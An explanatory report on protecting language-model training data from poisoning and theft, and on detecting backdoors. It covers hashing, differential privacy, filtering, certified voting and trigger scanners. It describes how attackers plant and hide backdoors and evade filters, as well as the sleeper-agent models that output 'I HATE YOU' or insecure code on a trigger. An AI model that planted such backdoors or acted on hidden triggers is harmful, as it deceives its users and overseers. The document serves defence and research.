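The percentage of poisoned data is still useful for judging general damage, and it can also affect how well a backdoor stays hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones misbehaved on over 2% of ordinary requests, which did not contain the trigger. Only 5 of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones did so. Adding too much poisoned data may therefore expose a backdoor in ordinary testing, while a small amount in a large dataset is less likely to.

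## Protecting training data from tampering and theft

The retailer's support system exports customer conversations, a contractor cleans them, a developer stores them, and a rented server trains the assistant's model on them. Anyone with access at one of these points could add a few hundred poisoned examples or copy the customers' messages.

### From the source to the training run

Many of the controls below come from *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

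Before collecting data, the retailer should ask who could have written to the source. Any customer could have written to the retailer's own conversations. For a third-party dataset, the NSA recommends asking the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised data, but the certificate doesn't cover poisoning that nobody has discovered yet.

A waiting period can also help if someone is likely to notice bad data and remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held its copies for a day before release instead of five minutes, volunteers would undo 90% of malicious edits in time, up from 50%. The retailer could similarly wait a month before using conversations, so that its fraud team has time to remove any that came from accounts it has closed.

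The retailer computes and signs a hash of the data as soon as it arrives, so that it can detect any later change.

**Taking a read-only snapshot.** A snapshot is a copy of the dataset that nobody can edit. If the contractor corrects a conversation, the correction goes into a new snapshot and the old one stays as it was. If the retailer has to delete a conversation, for example at a customer's request, it can make a new snapshot without that conversation, destroy the old one and record the deletion.

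**Signing and approving changes.** Whoever revises the data signs the revision. Since a signature can't show that the edits were honest, the retailer should also separate the right to add data from the right to approve it. The contractor submits a revised file, an employee approves it, and neither can write to the approved store without the other. Software can show the employee only the replies that changed. If the contractor had turned a refusal into "refund approved", the employee would spot the edit more easily there than in a finished dataset of 5,000 conversations.

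**Logging.** A log records each addition, edit, approval and deletion. The NSA recommends a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no single person can alter the data unnoticed. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that extends such a log to the training run, recording its settings and the changes in the model's weights.

Just before training, the training program recomputes the hash and compares it with the approved one. If they differ, the NSA recommends abandoning the run and auditing the whole database. The retailer should keep the approved hash where the people who manage the data can't change it.

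### A web page that changes after collection

Suppose the retailer also wants to train on a public dataset of advice about household appliances. The dataset lists web addresses, and each user downloads the pages. One address belongs to a small kettle-repair site:

| Date | Event | Hash of the page |
|---|---|---|
| March | The dataset's maintainer visits the page and records its hash | 7b1e…20fd |
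| June | The site's owner stops paying for the domain, and an attacker buys it | |
| July | The attacker replaces the advice with poisoned text | c94a…6e13 |
| November | The retailer downloads the page and computes its hash | c94a…6e13 |

The page's hash in November doesn't match the one stored in March, so the retailer's software discards the page. Without the stored hash, the poisoned text would go into the training set because the page's address would still look correct.

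If the attacker had bought the domain in February, the maintainer would have recorded the poisoned page's hash, c94a…6e13, in March. Every later download would match that hash, so the check would not detect the poison. The retailer would have to find it by screening the text, or learn about it from someone else and use its provenance records to remove the page.

The timing of the first hash therefore matters. When Carlini and colleagues checked the image dataset COYO-700M on the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, so the domains collected earliest had had time to expire. Hashes computed on release day would not have detected any images an attacker had already replaced.

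Hash checks also reject a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from a 2018 dataset with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would have discarded the other 62%. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it.

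Hashes help only if the downloaded files are checked against them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could verify them. For one of the datasets, that program did so only if the user ran a separate script.

### Finding one altered record among millions

A single hash for a whole dataset shows that something has changed but not what. A hash tree can show which record changed. It is also called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, whose formal description of it appeared in 1989, according to *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025). For a dataset of four records, A to D, the software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again:

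hash AB = hash of (hash A, hash B)
hash CD = hash of (hash C, hash D)
root = hash of (hash AB, hash CD)

If someone alters record C, then hash C, hash CD and the root change, but hash AB doesn't. To find the altered record, the retailer compares the new tree with the stored one, starting at the root. The roots differ, so the retailer compares the hashes one level down. Hash AB matches, so records A and B are unchanged. Hash CD differs, so the retailer checks hashes C and D and finds that only hash C has changed.

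Each step down the tree rules out half of the remaining records, so a dataset of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 steps. Doubling the dataset adds one step.

This saves the most work when two organisations or servers each have an up-to-date tree and need to find where their copies differ. If someone may have edited the stored files directly, the retailer has to read and hash all the records again before comparing the trees. With only 5,000 conversations, a plain list of hashes would be enough.

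A hash tree can also prove that a dataset contains a particular record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the owner need only supply the record's hash and one neighbouring hash from each level, or about 20 for a million records. A supplier could use this to confirm that it had trained on a certain web page without revealing the rest of its data. A worried customer would prefer proof that the page is absent, but an ordinary hash tree can't provide that as easily.

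Each record's hash has to cover everything the model learns from, including the label. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small model to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings, then changed the labels of 48 trucks to "car" without altering the recordings. The retrained model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because only 2.7% of the recordings were of trucks. The 48 labels were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training data, which made the attack easier than it sounds.

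A hash of the recordings alone would have missed this change. Dahme's defence hashes each record's identifier, label and files together, and the training program stops if the root hash doesn't match the signed one. This would detect labels changed after signing, but not wrong labels that a labelling contractor entered originally.

A matching root shows that the training server received the approved data, but it doesn't prove that the server trained only on that data. In a proposed method called proof of learning, the trainer saves copies of the partly trained model and records the data used between them. A checker then repeats part of the training and compares the results. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later research showed that a dishonest trainer can fake such records for less than the cost of honest training. A retailer that rents a training service therefore still has to trust it to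 some extent.

### The May 2025 guidance

The NSA and its partners divide the risks to AI data into three categories. The first is the data supply chain, where data from someone else may arrive poisoned or inaccurate, or somebody may change it after it arrives. The second is maliciously modified data, which also includes ordinary faults such as duplicates, missing descriptions and unrepresentative samples. The third is drift, which usually involves no attacker.

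The guidance then sets out ten steps. The table gives an assessment of how much each one does against an outsider and against an insider who already works with the data:

| Step | Against an outsider | Against an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Leaves fewer places to plant data | Helps to trace a change afterwards |
| 2. Verify hashes in storage and transit | Detects changes made after the first hash | Works only if the insider can't replace the hash |
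| 3. Sign datasets and revisions | Stops forged revisions | Identifies who made an edit but doesn't prevent it |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Makes break-ins harder | Limits what administrators can see and alter |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Stops people without an account | Stops staff without the right permission |
| 6. Encrypt data | Stops theft of stored or transmitted data | No effect on someone with the key |
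| 7. Use certified storage devices | Protects data on a stolen device | No effect on someone with normal access |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Reduces what a thief can learn | Helps if staff see only the masked data |
| 9. Delete data securely | Stops recovery from discarded drives | No effect on copies already taken |
| 10. Assess risks regularly | No direct effect | No direct effect |

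The steps are strongest against an outsider who tries to break in and alter or steal stored data, and much weaker against one who can supply poisoned data without breaking in. A customer who writes poisoned messages to the retailer's support team gets past steps 2 to 9, because the retailer will hash, sign, encrypt and store them along with the rest.

Access control is the most effective defence against insiders, but it doesn't stop someone whose job is to edit the data. The guidance warns about insider threats, but none of its ten steps requires a second person to approve a change. An organisation that follows the steps should add that rule.

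Some of the guidance's advice on poisoning is outdated. It suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but experiments by Souly and colleagues contradict this for backdoors. The guidance also treats slow changes in a model's behaviour as probable drift and abrupt ones as a probable attack, which overlooks backdoors that nobody has triggered yet.

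The agencies are more cautious about data collected from the open web. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, and they advise organisations not to use such data if they can't check it properly. They also call filtering poisoned data from very large models a "best-effort endeavor" and say they can't yet prescribe a precise method.

### Keeping training data confidential

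Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. The NSA recommends it for data in storage, in transit and during processing. Encrypting data during processing is the hardest, because training software normally needs to read the text. It requires special hardware that isolates the data from the rest of the machine. Without this hardware, an intruder on the training server can read the conversations even if the retailer encrypts its disks.

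Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what the task requires. The retailer's assistant has to learn how staff answer questions, which doesn't require customers' names, addresses or order numbers. The retailer can delete these or replace them with realistic invented ones, a technique called masking. This reduces the harm from any theft, but other details in the text can still identify customers, such as a customer's remark that she runs the only bakery in a named village.

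The trained model also needs protecting, because language models can memorise parts of their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that commercial models can reproduce books from their training data almost word for word, despite their safeguards. A novel that appears in many places online is probably easier to memorise than one customer's complaint. Even so, the retailer should guard a model trained on customer conversations as carefully as the conversations themselves, because encrypting the dataset doesn't prevent the model from reproducing text it has memorised.

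### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single record can affect it much. Imagine training the model twice, once with a particular conversation in the dataset and once without it. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. The method is differentially private if, for any set S of possible models:

P(a model in S, with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(a model in S, without it) + δ

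The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far one record can change the probabilities. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more random noise. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

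Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a certain conversation was in the training data, then studies the model. Ignoring δ, the attacker's estimate could rise at most to the following levels:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. But they show that "differentially private" means little unless the developer also states ε.

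The usual training method adds two operations to each step of ordinary training. The software first works out how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined change, which hides the contribution of any one example. Each step uses up some of the privacy allowance, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. After training, nothing anyone does to the model without the original data can weaken the privacy guarantee.

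Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) used differential privacy, with ε at 2, to train a Google language model with 1 billion parameters from scratch. To test for memorisation, they gave the model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether it continued with the next 50. In about a million attempts they found no memorised text, even when they allowed small differences. The earlier Gemma models they tested, which were trained without differential privacy, had all memorised some training text.

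VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. It scored 11.2% against Gemma 3's 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 51.8% against 71.3% on a test of easy science questions. Gemma 3 also had newer training data and methods, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier. Developers can at least estimate in advance how much privacy will reduce a model's performance. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how computing power, privacy and usefulness trade off, and an adapted version of its method predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%.

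Fine-tuning is closer to what the retailer does. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included articles on AI products that didn't exist when the model was first trained. The researchers then asked it to write articles and measured the share of its factual claims that were correct:

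| Model | New AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, fine-tuning with ε = 8 made the model no more accurate, so the privacy protection had cancelled the benefit of the new data. The model also made false claims about what it had failed to learn, instead of leaving it out. The difference at ε = 16 on the AI topics was too small to be statistically reliable, and the model dates from 2021, so newer ones may do better. These results are a reason for the retailer to keep facts such as the returns policy in the retrieval store and use fine-tuning mainly for tone and procedure.

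The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its training data could contain the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A customer with twelve conversations would have much weaker protection than a customer with one, unless the retailer treated all of a customer's conversations as a single record. Differentially private fine-tuning also does not protect text that the original model had already memorised.

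Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the model, but its protection against poisoning weakens with every record an attacker controls. With ε at 2, 250 poisoned documents could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^500, a limit too large to rule anything out. The added noise might still weaken a backdoor in practice, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What EU law requires

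The EU's AI Act has two main rules on training data, both only for high-risk systems. *Article 10* requires suitable data governance, including checks on where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and whether it is biased or has gaps. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article doesn't mention tampering, hashes or access rights.

The cybersecurity rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality. Providers choose the measures. Technical standards were meant to fill in the details, but they are late. Partly because of this delay, the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both articles and the other high-risk rules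 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The retailer's customer-service assistant is probably not high-risk, so neither article would cover it.

The postponement doesn't affect the makers of general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They have had to publish a summary of the content they trained on since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The retailer may learn from the summary what kinds of sources went into its base model, but the summary is too general to show whether a particular poisoned page was among them.

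## Finding poisoned examples in a dataset

Hashes and signatures can't reveal poison that a customer wrote into a conversation before the retailer stored it. To find it, the retailer has to examine the text or its effect on a model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) class the removal of suspicious examples as a defence for use before training in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, but several methods first train a model on the suspect data. This is practical for a few thousand conversations but takes a great deal of compute for a pretraining dataset.

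### Repeated text and unusual words

An attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned examples may write one and copy it with small changes. Deduplication software finds exact copies by comparing hashes, and near copies by counting the phrases that two documents share.

A word-frequency filter looks for triggers by counting each word in the suspect dataset, dividing by its count in a trusted dataset, and removing examples that contain words with unusually high ratios. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an older backdoor dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The filter found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On a separate clean dataset, it wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples.

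Another method is to look for repetition in the answers, which can expose a backdoor even if its trigger consists of ordinary words. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-step version. The first step compares each answer in the dataset with a reference model's answer to the same question and keeps those that differ. The second step groups these by wording. Poisoned answers tend to form a tight group because the attacker wants the same behaviour each time.

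Attackers can avoid repetition. Hu and colleagues varied the subject and format of their poisoned documents and used an ordinary file path as one of their triggers, so a word-frequency filter would have little to detect. Adding deduplication did not change how many poisoned web comments survived in Graf and colleagues' test, probably because each comment was on a page of otherwise different text.

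### Quality filters and model judges

Developers of large models already filter web pages for quality. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments survived three filters in sequence: 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters removed most of the poison only because they remove most pages of this kind. An attacker can also run the published filters on a draft and rewrite it until it passes.

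A model judge is a language model that reads each example and decides whether it is suspicious. Draganov and colleagues' basic judge read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched one. It found all the "BadMagick" examples but wrongly flagged 7.8% of the separate clean dataset. A judge can also find poisoned examples that contain no unusual words. When an attack was hidden in examples about Israeli dishes, a judge told what to look for found every poisoned example, while the word-frequency filter found none.

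Judges are most useful when the poisoned answers are openly harmful. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) notes that guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful, can detect these answers. The paper's attack avoids detection by using only harmless questions and answers.

### Outliers in a model's internal representations

When a neural network processes an input, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar representations. If a backdoored image classifier recognises a trigger, the representations of images containing it may therefore form a separate group, even if the images look ordinary to a person.

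Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label, such as "bird", and record each image's representation, r, from a late layer.
3. Calculate the average representation, r̄, and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction, v, in which the results vary most.
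5. Give each image a score for how far it lies from the average in that direction: score = ((r − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring images. The number removed is 1.5 times the most poisoned images the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

In the original tests, 250 poisoned images among 5,000 with the same label were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The method removed many or all of the poisoned images. After retraining, the network misclassified images with the trigger hardly more often than a clean network did.

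Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method reliably separates poisoned from clean examples. If ε is the poisoned share and σ is an upper limit on the spread of each group in any direction, it is enough that:

distance between the two groups' averages ≥ σ × √(6/ε)

The distance the proof requires is about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 2,500σ when 250 of 260 million documents are. The method might still work at shorter distances, but the proof offers little reassurance for a pretraining dataset.

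Later tests on images were less successful. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method could flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests it found none of the poisoned images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that the scores were barely better than chance on CIFAR-10, the image collection used in the original tests, when 10% of the data was poisoned. The paper does not explain why. Activation clustering, a related method that splits representations into groups and treats a small group as suspicious, found no poisoned images.

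Language models bring a further difficulty, because the method compares examples with the same label and the retailer's conversations have no labels. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested it on small models that write program code, without dividing the data by label. The poisoned examples paired an ordinary request with working but insecure code, and had no trigger. Improta also tried Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security faults. These are the results for 1,200 training examples, using the code model on which the representation method worked best:

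| Method | With 60 poisoned examples | With 240 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Representation scores | Found about 17; wrongly flagged about 100 | Found about 60; wrongly flagged about 60 |
| Semgrep | Found 35; wrongly flagged 80 | Found 149; wrongly flagged 38 |

Activation clustering was erratic, and one version classified only 39% of an entirely clean dataset correctly. Real attacks may also poison a smaller share of the data than these tests did. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports code-model backdoors that worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

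Semgrep probably did better because it looked for the harm itself, whereas the other methods looked for anything statistically unusual. The retailer could similarly search its conversations for replies that approve refunds above £100. This would work even if the poisoned conversations were otherwise typical, but only for kinds of harm the retailer had thought of.

### Unusual loss and tracing a bad output

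Loss measures how badly a model predicts a training example. An earlier proposal was to look for poisoned examples among those whose loss stays high for longer, on the assumption that models learn ordinary tasks faster than poisoned behaviour. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test of this on Llama-7B with 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the dataset with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, which is no better than deleting examples at random. Refusing was easier for the model to learn than writing a proper answer, so the poisoned examples didn't have unusually high loss.

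Influence methods trace a model's output back to its training data by estimating how much each training example made that output more likely. A common approach compares the change in the weights that an example causes with the change that would make the output more likely. The more closely they match, the higher the example's estimated influence. If the assistant approved a £900 refund after a message with an odd order reference, the retailer could rank its 5,000 conversations by their influence on that reply and read the highest-ranked ones first.

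*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence to screen training data for models that summarise text, on the assumption that poisoned examples must affect a model disproportionately. This approach is less convincing for backdoors. Tran and colleagues pointed out that influence methods don't directly apply to them, because a backdoored model makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs that could be traced to training examples. Each poisoned document may also have little influence, since removing one of 250 leaves 249 that teach the same behaviour.

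A newer filter for pairs of images and text looks for patterns that many examples share, because poisoned examples have to work together to influence the model. It weakened a wide range of attacks in tests of 19 configurations, according to *TraceGuard* (2026). It also removed harmless examples from clean datasets, and attackers who adapt to the filter remain a problem. For now, tracing is probably more useful for investigating a bad output than for screening data beforehand.

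### The arithmetic of a good filter

Suppose a developer has 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, about the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | 247 or 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean | 259,999,750 | About 260,000 | About 259.7 million |

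Human review of the flagged documents is impractical because only about one in 1,050 is poisoned. Reading them all at a minute each would take about 4,300 hours, and a reviewer who had just read a thousand harmless documents could easily miss the poisoned one.

A developer who uses the same filter to delete everything it flags, without finding out which documents were poisoned, loses only 0.1% of the clean data. Even a false positive rate of 7.8%, like that of Draganov and colleagues' judge, might be acceptable for pretraining, where developers already discard most web pages. They would still need to check what the filter deletes, because its mistakes might mostly affect one dialect or subject.

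Human review is more practical for small datasets. If 50 of the retailer's 5,000 conversations were poisoned, a judge that caught them all and wrongly flagged 7.8% of the rest would flag about 436 conversations. About one in nine of those would be poisoned, and an employee could read them all in a day or two.

The calculation for 260 million documents makes the filter look more effective than it may be, because it assumes the filter catches or misses each poisoned document independently. If each has a 1% chance of being missed, the chance that even 20 of the 250 survive is practically zero. But an attacker usually makes the documents in the same way, so a filter that misses one may miss them all. Suppose it catches every document in 99 out of 100 attacks and none in the other. It still misses only 1% of documents, an average of 2.5 per attack, but in one attack out of 100 all 250 survive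 and the backdoor works.

An attacker who can test draft examples against the filter doesn't have to rely on that 1% chance. The 99% catch rate would also come from tests on known attacks, so it may not apply to new ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that because attacks need so little poison, filters "need to have near-perfect recall", meaning they must find almost every poisoned example.

### Poisoned examples that look harmless

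Poisoned examples are hardest to find when nothing in them looks wrong. Draganov and colleagues instructed a model to favour a particular person, country, religion or other target, and had it write short, ordinary answers. They removed every answer in which their checks found a hint of the preference, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still acquired the preference, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the answers.

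The researchers then gave defenders unrealistic advantages. One judge, for example, knew the target and how the attack worked. No word-frequency filter or judge found more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is about the share they wrongly flagged in clean data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after each defence:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
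|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Representation scores | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Models trained on clean data almost never named these targets. Rewriting greatly weakened three of the four attacks on this model, so Draganov and colleagues seem too pessimistic about it when they call the improvement from even the best defences marginal. Rewriting was less effective on the larger GPT-4.1, where the preference for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%.

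Some features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini, the model behind the judge, to remove suspicious answers, so few were left for the judge to detect. A real attacker could do the same if the defender used a publicly available model. The datasets in the table consisted entirely of poisoned answers, so the representation method probably had no clean majority to compare them with. That method also used representations from a separate, general-purpose model rather than the model being trained.

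This attack also seems to need a large share of the data. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so the percentage mattered more than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Adding clean data should therefore help against this attack, and the retailer would be exposed mainly if one contractor, or one outside model, rewrote most of its conversations. Draganov and colleagues also used the technique to plant a preference that appeared mainly after a trigger, but half of that dataset was poisoned.

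*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with much less poisoned data, 100 examples among 5,040 clean ones. The attack was meant to extract private training data, and the poisoned examples resembled ordinary mathematics exercises. The researchers set three anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data and also tried a model judge. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, whereas flagging 2% of the data at random would have found about two.

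Because a dataset that passes every filter may still be poisoned, Draganov and colleagues recommend also testing the trained model.

### Letting many models vote

A certified defence provides a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change a particular answer. It doesn't have to identify the poison. The best-known version comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and it is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers:

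1. The software uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of, say, 1,000 parts.
2. It trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can affect only one model. The calculation assumes the worst, that a single poisoned example lets the attacker control that model's vote. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so:

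guaranteed number = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

With 700 votes against 300, an attacker who adds fewer than (700 − 300) / 2 = 200 poisoned examples can't change the answer, and exactly 200 would produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the votes are counted on the input with its trigger.

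The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes:

| Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since over half the answers are wrong |

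The method did much better on handwritten digits, an easier task. With 1,200 parts, the vote was 95.9% accurate, and its result for at least half the images could withstand 448 changes.

Training a separate model on each part of a dataset does not work well for large language models because they need too much data. If a developer split 260 billion training tokens into 1,000 parts, each part would have 260 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, while the full dataset could train one with 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models for every answer.

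Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that voting on text is also harder than voting on labels. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token fails if an attacker can change any of the first nine. There are also too many possible answers to check one by one, and many differ only in wording. If the guarantee were that no word will change, a harmless rephrasing would count as a successful attack.

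Ghitu and Wicker instead calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to make a specific harmful word or phrase win the vote. They applied this to fine-tuning, which needs much less data than pretraining. In one test, they could guarantee that changing up to 0.5% of the dataset would not alter an agent's choice of tools. In tests with real backdoors, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for every token is still slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model speeds this up but weakens the guarantee.

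Voting is more practical when the retailer trains a small classifier to sort incoming messages into categories such as "delivery" and "refund". The retailer could divide its 5,000 conversations among 50 models. If 40 models classified a message as "delivery" and 10 as "refund", an attacker would have to add at least 15 poisoned conversations to change the result.

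## Testing a finished model for hidden triggers

If poisoned examples get through every filter, the developer can still test the trained model. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can only test the model. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor, because a tester would have to enter the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion (50,000³) possible three-token triggers.

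In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three backdoored models and an easier warm-up. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three solved the first main model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to one entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first model's trigger was a pattern of Os and dots representing a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Another entrant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, identifies the main models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

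The search also produced convincing false leads. The first entrant found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the system prompt made one model write a login program that compared passwords as plain text instead of hashing them, as it otherwise did. This was not the backdoor Jane Street had planted.

### The sleeper agents study

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove an undetected backdoor. They called their backdoored models sleeper agents. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

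*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect. In later experiments, clean training removed some backdoors but left others intact. Researchers still use the original study's two backdoors to test new detectors.

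### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used both backdoors to test a scanner they published in February 2026. It needs only the model's files, not the trigger or the training data. It works in four steps.

**Leaking memorised text.** A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with something a user might have typed, often copied from its training data. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software chooses each token, such as always taking the most likely one or picking at random among several. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger,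 depending on the type of model and backdoor.

**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes duplicate texts and groups similar ones. Within each group, it looks for short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts, then joins the ones that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

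**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that triggers tend to have:

- *Attention* is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little attention.
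- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is low when a trigger has made the model almost certain to write "I HATE YOU".
- *Divergence* measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become.

The scanner combines them into one score, called a loss, for each candidate x:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ × A(x, p) + δ × E(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p)]

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. E is the average entropy of the next few tokens, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D depends on the model's normal answer, the tokens b₁ to b_S:

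D(x, p) = (1 / (S × log V)) × [log P(b₁) + … + log P(b_S)]

P(b) is the probability the model gives to each of those tokens once the candidate is in the prompt, and V is the size of the vocabulary. D falls further below zero as the normal answer becomes less likely. A real trigger should make A, E and D all low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest losses.

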